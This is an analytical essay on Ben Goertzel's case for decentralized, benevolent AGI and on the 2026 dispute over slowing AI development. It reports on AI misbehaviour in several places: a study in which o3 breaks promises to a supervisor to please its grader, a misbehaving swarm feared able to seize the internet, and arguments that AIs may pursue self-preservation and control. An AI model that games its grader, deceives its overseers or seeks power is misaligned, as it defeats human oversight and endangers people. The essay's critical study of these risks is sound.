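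If AGI needs data centers that cost billions of dollars, the people who own them could also end up in control, however many people hold tokens. Goertzel replies that Hyperon doesn't need such data centers. He thinks a large network of ordinary machines, including people's phones and laptops, could do the training if predictive coding can be made to work at scale. He told Shapira that in the meantime his project needs a lot more computing power and will have its own server farms.

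### Copies that nobody can recall

Goertzel also compares AGI with open-source software, which he says is often safer than closed software. Many people can look for flaws and fix them. This works for an operating system like Linux because its users want the fixes. But someone who has downloaded an AI model to make a weapon doesn't want a fix that would prevent this, and the developer can't take the copy back.

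Goertzel accepts this about ordinary open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can train away. Anthropic has also warned that models could be misused for cyber and biological attacks, though it said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Goertzel answers that his AGI would be hard to copy in any useful way, because much of its intelligence would be in the network. Anyone can copy Wikipedia, but the copy goes stale without the editors. Similarly, a stolen snapshot of the AGI would lack the other agents, their reputations and a shared picture of the world that keeps improving. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes a technique called cryptographic laterality to make the network even harder to copy.

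Goertzel acknowledges that an outdated copy of the AGI might be enough for an attack. He imagines a group that uses an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network to design a virus that kills most of humanity, then waits in a bunker for a month. The rest of the network could be far more intelligent and still respond too late. He argues that secrecy wouldn't reliably stop such a group either, since spies steal secrets and engineers reverse-engineer products. That's true, but a secret that lasts two years gives people two years to prepare vaccines and detectors, time they wouldn't have after an open release.

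Making the network hard to copy would also remove one of the best things about open source: users who hate what a project's leaders do can take the code and start their own version. They couldn't do this if a copy was useless without the network. Goertzel points out that if copies can't run independently, the main danger comes from whoever governs the shared system. Protecting against thieves therefore makes it even more important to solve the voting problem, which he hasn't yet done.

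### The mindplex

Even if the network's owners governed it well, the world might contain many superintelligences with different aims. Shapira told Goertzel that he would love a decentralized future but couldn't see how it would stay in balance if all the players had superhuman power.

Goertzel expects the AIs to form what he calls a mindplex, something halfway between a mind and a society. AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly instead of putting their thoughts into speech or email, so they could coordinate much more closely than any human society. He also thinks there is a strong mathematical argument that cooperation is more efficient than conflict, since agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that hide things from each other.

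This doesn't answer Shapira's question. A group that shares everything may do better than a group that shares nothing, but one member could do better still by taking everyone's ideas and hiding its own. Goertzel didn't say what would prevent that. When Shapira asked whether the AIs would care about humans or just have to coexist with them, Goertzel said that they would care if people built them properly, and that a mindplex could also be malevolent. So the safety of his mindplex depends mainly on the values of the AIs in it, and having many AIs is not enough.

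### The years before superintelligence

Goertzel thinks the most dangerous time will be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when machines are roughly as clever as people and many people are trying to use them for their own ends. He also worries about job losses. Rich countries may pay an income to people whose work disappears, but he asks who will do that in the Central African Republic, and he fears terrorism and fascist crackdowns if nobody does.

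Goertzel asked Shapira whether, during this period, he would be more afraid of groups in every country each doing their own thing with a human-level AGI, or of Trump, Xi and Putin each controlling one. Goertzel would like a wise, democratic world government to manage the process, but he considers that science fiction.

Your answer probably depends on which disaster you have in mind. If you are picturing a dictator who can never be removed, you'll want as many people as possible to have AGI, but if it's the group in the bunker, you'll want very few to have it. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that a measure against one kind of AI disaster can make another more likely, and gives control versus distribution as a leading example.

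But I don't think these are really alternatives.

Governments can use open code too, and they have more computers than most people. Goertzel concedes that a determined state could sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. Small groups everywhere could therefore have AGI while the US, Chinese and Russian governments run much bigger versions, which would combine the two outcomes he asked Shapira to choose between.

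There also won't be much time to learn how to run a decentralized network's elections. Goertzel himself forecasts that the dangerous period will last between six months and about three years, so the network's governance has to work before the AGI arrives.

### Why he would speed everyone up

Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would make every AI research group faster or slower. Goertzel first wished for one that distinguished between groups. When Shapira said that it would double everyone's speed, Goertzel chose to speed up: "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." Doubling every group's speed would not change the order in which they reached AGI.

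Goertzel calls himself closer to "d/acc" than "e/acc", meaning he favors accelerating decentralized or defensive technology rather than all technology. An AGI could help cure diseases and aging, and in 2010 he wrote that people who avoid building a beneficial one because of speculative fears are "killing my grandma". He also thinks civilization is in danger without AGI, because nuclear weapons exist, much worse biological weapons may exist soon, and he doesn't trust everybody who controls them.

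These are better reasons to want a good AGI soon than to turn the dial, which would also halve the time left to finish ASI:Chain's constitution and learn how to keep any AGI under control. And if Goertzel is wrong about being ahead, as Hyperon's modest results so far suggest, turning the dial would only help the companies he distrusts win sooner.

He also has a financial interest. The ASI token was worth a total of $541 million on the day of the debate, according to Shapira, and demand for it should rise if agents use it to pay each other. Goertzel leads the alliance behind it and is raising money for OpenBGI. That interest is a reason to be careful with his claim that the safest AGI is the kind he is building. It doesn't make his arguments wrong, though, and he thought AI should be decentralized long before there were any tokens to sell.

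Competition makes the problem worse. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition calling for an international way to control the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their employers as stuck because none could risk slowing down alone. A successful decentralized network would add another competitor, and it would have no chief executive who could agree to stop.

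### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to control it. The OpenAI swarm also alarmed him. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

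In 2023, when some researchers asked for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models scheme and cheat in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wanted each leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he didn't propose to stop training models. Their governments would help them agree and would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

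Goertzel attacked the essay two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He agreed with much of it, including that companies were proceeding without enough care, but he thought sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He traced this to human nature, arguing that evolution made people both selfish and loyal to their group, that civilization made the two harder to reconcile, and that people tell themselves flattering stories about how well they manage it. He said this applied to him as well.

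All of that could be true whether or not a slowdown is a good idea. If everyone has mixed motives, Amodei's don't make him wrong. Simple self-interest also doesn't easily explain Goertzel's hostility, since a slowdown that applied only to the biggest labs would help him overtake them.

Other critics who did not share Goertzel's politics had the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

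Goertzel particularly fears that regulation will hand control of AGI to a small elite. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. He also acknowledged that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power. Such exemptions would protect a small project like OpenBGI, at least until it built something powerful.

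The word "abortive" in Goertzel's title has looked a little less fair since November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic, and he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still thought that stopping altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. But the evaluators' presence alone doesn't slow development, and the steps that would slow it need other companies and governments to agree.

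Goertzel's better objection is that a pause would be hard to enforce. In his earlier essay on catastrophe, he argues that countries can only check that others have paused if AGI requires huge, visible data centers. Even then, he notes, Anthropic concedes that arms-control treaties took decades to build and that there isn't that much time. Poor countries would also be giving up a technology that, unlike nuclear missiles, was making them richer.

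If Hyperon works on ordinary computers, there will be no data center to inspect. Goertzel concludes that people should make sure a good open network reaches AGI first. Someone who shares Amodei's worries could draw the opposite conclusion, because it is at least possible to verify a slowdown today, and Goertzel's success would make that impossible.

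## Why does Goertzel expect AGI to be benevolent?

The MindFest lecture dealt with humanity's place after AGI only briefly, in a chapter of about two and a half minutes that Theories of Everything titled "Super AGI will overshadow humanity". Goertzel said more in an interview that Chace summarized, probably in mid-2023, since it mentions Sam Altman's recent appearance before Congress. He said that with a benign superintelligence, people could have nearly any outcome they wanted, and the challenge would be choosing one. Some would stay broadly human and get rid of most of the pain. Others would merge with the superintelligence, and anyone who couldn't decide could copy themselves and do both.

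In the same interview, Goertzel said a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to people. He was answering Yudkowsky, who expects extinction, but indifference isn't very reassuring, since most people are indifferent to frogs and still drain the ponds they live in. The future Goertzel expects depends on the AGI caring about people, and he told Shapira that it would if its makers built it properly.

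### The Scary Idea

The argument goes back to Goertzel's 2010 post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, republished. The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel shared many of the Singularity Institute's other views. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with the two agreeing that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

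Goertzel said he had never found a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a rough copy of them would soon drift away from them. It would also improve itself too fast for anyone to stop (a "hard takeoff"). Unless its makers had proved it friendly, it would end up with no respect for people's right to exist.

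He agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises, but he found only the one about random minds plausible. Human values have changed throughout history and seemed fairly robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He now expects a significantly superhuman system within a year of the first human-level one, which brings him closer to his opponents on this point.

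Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof would depend on assumptions about physics that physicists may revise, and because nobody knows how to turn "safety" into an exact mathematical goal. By May 2024 he was calling provably safe AGI "Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept" in the title of a post. In 2010 he had proposed instead to build artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics, and then decide what to do next, with a pause as one option. Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 is similar, since he thinks AI systems have only recently become worth studying in this way.

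In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI. This claim is more limited than the title suggests. When Goertzel accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, a commenter pointed out that the book doesn't say this.

Their main reason is that developers grow today's AI instead of designing it piece by piece. Training adjusts a network's numbers until its behavior scores well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. They compare this to evolution, which favored people who liked energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. Similarly, a superintelligence might want something that only resembled what its makers had rewarded, and keeping people alive might not be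 the best way to get it.

An AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that staying in existence and gaining control over the environment are useful for almost any goal, so an AI could come to pursue them whatever its makers wanted.

Goertzel would have trouble arguing that the book's restriction exempts Hyperon, because OmegaClaw still relies partly on language models. Even if predictive coding replaced backpropagation, people would still be growing the networks.

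### What orthogonality rules out

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. Goertzel told Shapira it was "very dishonest and misleading", although he thinks it is probably true as stated. He objects that a possible combination can still be too unlikely to matter. In people, goals are interwoven with the rest of the mind, and he expects the same of AGI.

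Shapira broke the dispute into three claims: that a brilliant, nasty AI is possible, that such AIs are common among possible minds, and that people will build one. Goertzel accepted that such AIs are probably possible but wasn't sure how common they are. He said what matters is what people will build, and Shapira agreed.

So they disagree about the thesis less than the word "dishonest" suggests. The thesis matters because it means we can't assume a superintelligence would be kind simply because it was intelligent. Goertzel doesn't assume this. He said a hostile AGI might well become compassionate as it grew smarter, but he had tried and failed to convince himself of this.

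In his October 2025 reply, Goertzel goes further and claims that language models already show that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal. He points out that training can influence how the models behave, but this seems to be evidence that they are orthogonal. If a developer can train the same model to be kind or cruel, its intelligence doesn't determine its values. The influence of training does support the claim that people can teach an AI values, which is more useful to Goertzel.

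### Mind children

Goertzel grants that a random mind probably wouldn't care about people, but he says nobody is going to build one. He expects real AGIs to be "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He told Shapira that a random kid wouldn't love him either, but his own kids aren't random, because he raised them.

The way language models learn gives some support to Goertzel's expectation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that their training texts contain a wide range of human perspectives, goals and values.

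But an AGI could be far from random and still be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies try to build a good mind and fail, not that they choose one at random. Human culture isn't a perfectly safe starting point either. Goertzel sees selfishness and self-deception in human nature, and an AGI might inherit both.

### Does intelligence bring compassion?

Goertzel argues that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be warmer toward others. Humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do, because their intelligence lets them empathize with beings unlike themselves. He was more cautious in 2010, when he wrote that nobody yet fully understood how intelligence and empathy were related.

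Mammals also differ from reptiles in ways that have little to do with intelligence. Mothers nurse their young and many species live in groups, so evolution favored animals that respond to each other's distress. Octopuses are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone and aren't known for compassion. An AGI wouldn't have a mammal's evolutionary history, so its makers would have to give it another source of concern for others. Even humans run factory farms, despite their compassion.

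*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some evidence about how an AI's conduct changes as training makes it more capable. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The run used reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers wanted to know whether o3 was learning to do what its developers intended or to please the grader. You normally can't tell, because both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

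To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Then each copy had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The late version had become much more sensitive to what the grader wanted, rather than simply less honest. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, although its strength varied.

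This counts against the idea that good values grow along with intelligence. The evidence comes from only one training run, though, and keeping promises isn't the same as compassion. Goertzel could also say he expected this result. He told Chace that treating intelligence as reward maximization is dangerous, and he wants to build AGI another way. But then he would be claiming that intelligence brings compassion only in minds with the right design, so the compassion would come mostly from the design.

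Even real compassion might not make an AGI safe for humans. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. An AGI that cared equally about all sentient beings could reason the same way. If a digital mind were happier than a person and used less energy, compassion alone might lead it to favor replacing people. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he wanted anyone who preferred to stay human to be able to. An AGI would need to share that commitment as well as being compassionate.

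### Minds without one fixed goal

A standard example of a dangerous AI is one whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into them. Goertzel finds it implausible that a mind could understand the universe deeply yet have such a narrow goal. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) discussed the warnings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom alongside the theory of open-ended intelligence, which David Weinbaum developed with Viktoras Veitas.

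*Open-Ended Motivations* calls a mind's drive to preserve itself individuation, and its drive to become something new self-transcendence. It traces its theory partly to Gilles Deleuze and to Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought the basic law of mind was a tendency to take habits. Goertzel told Chace that an open-ended intelligence would have fluid goals that respond to its surroundings, and that rigid goal-seekers are much less likely to become superintelligent.

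*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a practical reason to think so. Any distant goal has so many possible steps toward it that a mind has to ignore nearly all of them. A mixture of values, each triggered by different situations, picks out steps that worked in the past.

But a mind with a thousand goals also needs energy and materials, and it needs to stay in existence. Individuation is already a drive to stay in existence, which is the goal of most concern in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Shapira compared the problem to a shared game board, where one player's success can mean another's defeat. Goertzel called this "very childish and irrelevant". He said he can beat his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at freeze tag, but that this hardly sums up what he has achieved in life. That's true, but a mind with no interest in beating people can still harm them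 by using resources they need.

Goertzel's own theory of evil allows for open-ended minds to turn evil. In his essay on Amodei, he says evil arises when one of the two drives becomes too strong. Too much individuation makes a mind's boundaries rigid and confining, and too much self-transcendence makes it grandiose. He thinks the usual cause is a struggle with other systems over limited resources, and the arms race he fears fits that description.

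### Keeping good values

If an AGI's goals can change, something has to stop it from ceasing to care about people. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving an AGI metagoals, or goals about how its goals may change, and presents mathematics for them. He prefers metagoals to guardrails, unchangeable code or a second AI that monitors the first, because an AGI could work around those safeguards or persuade someone to remove them.

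The simplest version uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let x be the state of the system, F(x) its state after a round of self-modification, and d the distance between two states. Suppose there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two states:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

Each round then brings any two states closer together, and repeated rounds lead to a single fixed point, where x = F(x) and nothing changes any more. (Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over states, since nobody can predict exactly how an AGI will behave.)

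For example, let x be the share of its effort that an AGI spends helping people, and let F(x) = 0.5x + 0.4. An AGI that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.725. One that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825, and both approach 0.8.

However, if you replace the 0.4 with 0.05, both end up at 0.1 and stay there just as reliably. The theorem can show that an AGI's goals will settle, but showing that those goals will be good requires a separate argument.

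Goertzel also considers letting goals change slowly, which he calls moderated goal evolution. For this he can use Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under different conditions. The theorem gives no general method for finding that point, so he relies on approximations. Slow changes can still add up. If a goal keeps 99% of its strength at each revision, about 5% is left after 300 revisions.

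He acknowledges that the work is incomplete. The paper calls its proofs "roughly sketched" and says the problem is "not going to be fully solvable in any general and realistic way".

In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year on further analysis and had convinced himself that an AGI will very probably keep its beneficial goals as it modifies itself, if it is already compassionate, has the right design and is above some threshold of intelligence. He hasn't been able to show this for an AGI that is only just at human level. Such a system can't model itself and the world well enough to simulate the effects of a change before making it, as a superintelligence could.

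The AGI has to get through the human-level stage first. Shapira worried that an early, unstable version might settle on something horrible, and that stability would then keep it there. Goertzel thinks the main obstacle to a proof is that nobody has a usable formal model of the human world. *TsviBT's Shortform* (TsviBT, 2024) gives another reason to expect trouble: a highly capable mind keeps learning, and its values would have to survive the deep changes and strong forces that learning brings to everything in it.

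OmegaClaw has had much more basic problems. Goertzel said it sometimes completely misunderstands what its user wants and does the wrong thing. It can rewrite its own code while running, and it has occasionally disabled itself. His team now has it try each change on a clone first.

These are failures of competence. They provide little evidence about whether a compassionate goal system would last, because OmegaClaw didn't have one yet. Goertzel hoped to add one by the end of the summer and start experimenting in the fall. Testing on a clone is sensible, but it mainly catches changes that break the program. A clone that worked perfectly but cared slightly less about people could pass unless the test also measured its goals.

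### Raising an AGI

Goertzel doesn't think alignment is especially hard, and he compares it to raising children. You can raise a child like an attack dog or to be warm and loving, and the loving approach often works, though there is no guarantee. He has five children, and told Shapira that the three adults had turned out to be pretty nice people.

Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn and that upbringing brings it out. He said engineers would have to give an AGI this capacity by designing a mind that tries to understand itself and others and has compassion among its top goals. People would then raise it by working with it on beneficial projects.

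This gives up most of the analogy. Evolution has already equipped babies to love their parents, so parents don't have to design that part. Nobody would expect a crocodile raised the same way to turn out like Goertzel's children. Parents find upbringing manageable, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will kill everyone because of its equivalent of a baby's inborn dispositions.

Parents also have about eighteen years when they are usually stronger than their child and know more, while on Goertzel's schedule an AGI's makers would have a year at most. Parents have to judge a child by its behavior, and Højmark and colleagues found that judging o3 this way was unreliable. A model that acts to get its grader's approval can behave just like a well-raised one until the grader wants something bad or stops watching.

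The big companies use the analogy too. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Amodei compares the document that describes Claude's intended character to "a letter from a deceased parent sealed until adulthood". But Altman gets nervous when he hears that people think it's safe to keep training because their model is a nice guy.

### π percent

When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said it wasn't a very useful question because nobody has a rational way to estimate the answer. If he had to pick a number, he said, it would be "π percent", about 3.14%, because pi is a very nice number. He thought a figure below 0.01% was too optimistic about geopolitics, given the dangers he sees even without AGI. He also said that working out a number wouldn't change what he does.

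However, it could matter a great deal to whether he should speed up. Suppose the risk from AGI really is π percent (about 3.14%), a two-year delay would cut it to 2%, and other dangers carry a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. The delay would then remove about 1.14 percentage points of risk and add 0.4, so it would be worthwhile.

Goertzel's best reply would be that AGI could also cure diseases and aging. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 1.5% of everyone alive would die during a two-year delay. If AGI would have saved them all, the delay would do people alive today more harm than good. But extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, so anyone who gives those people much weight should still prefer to wait.
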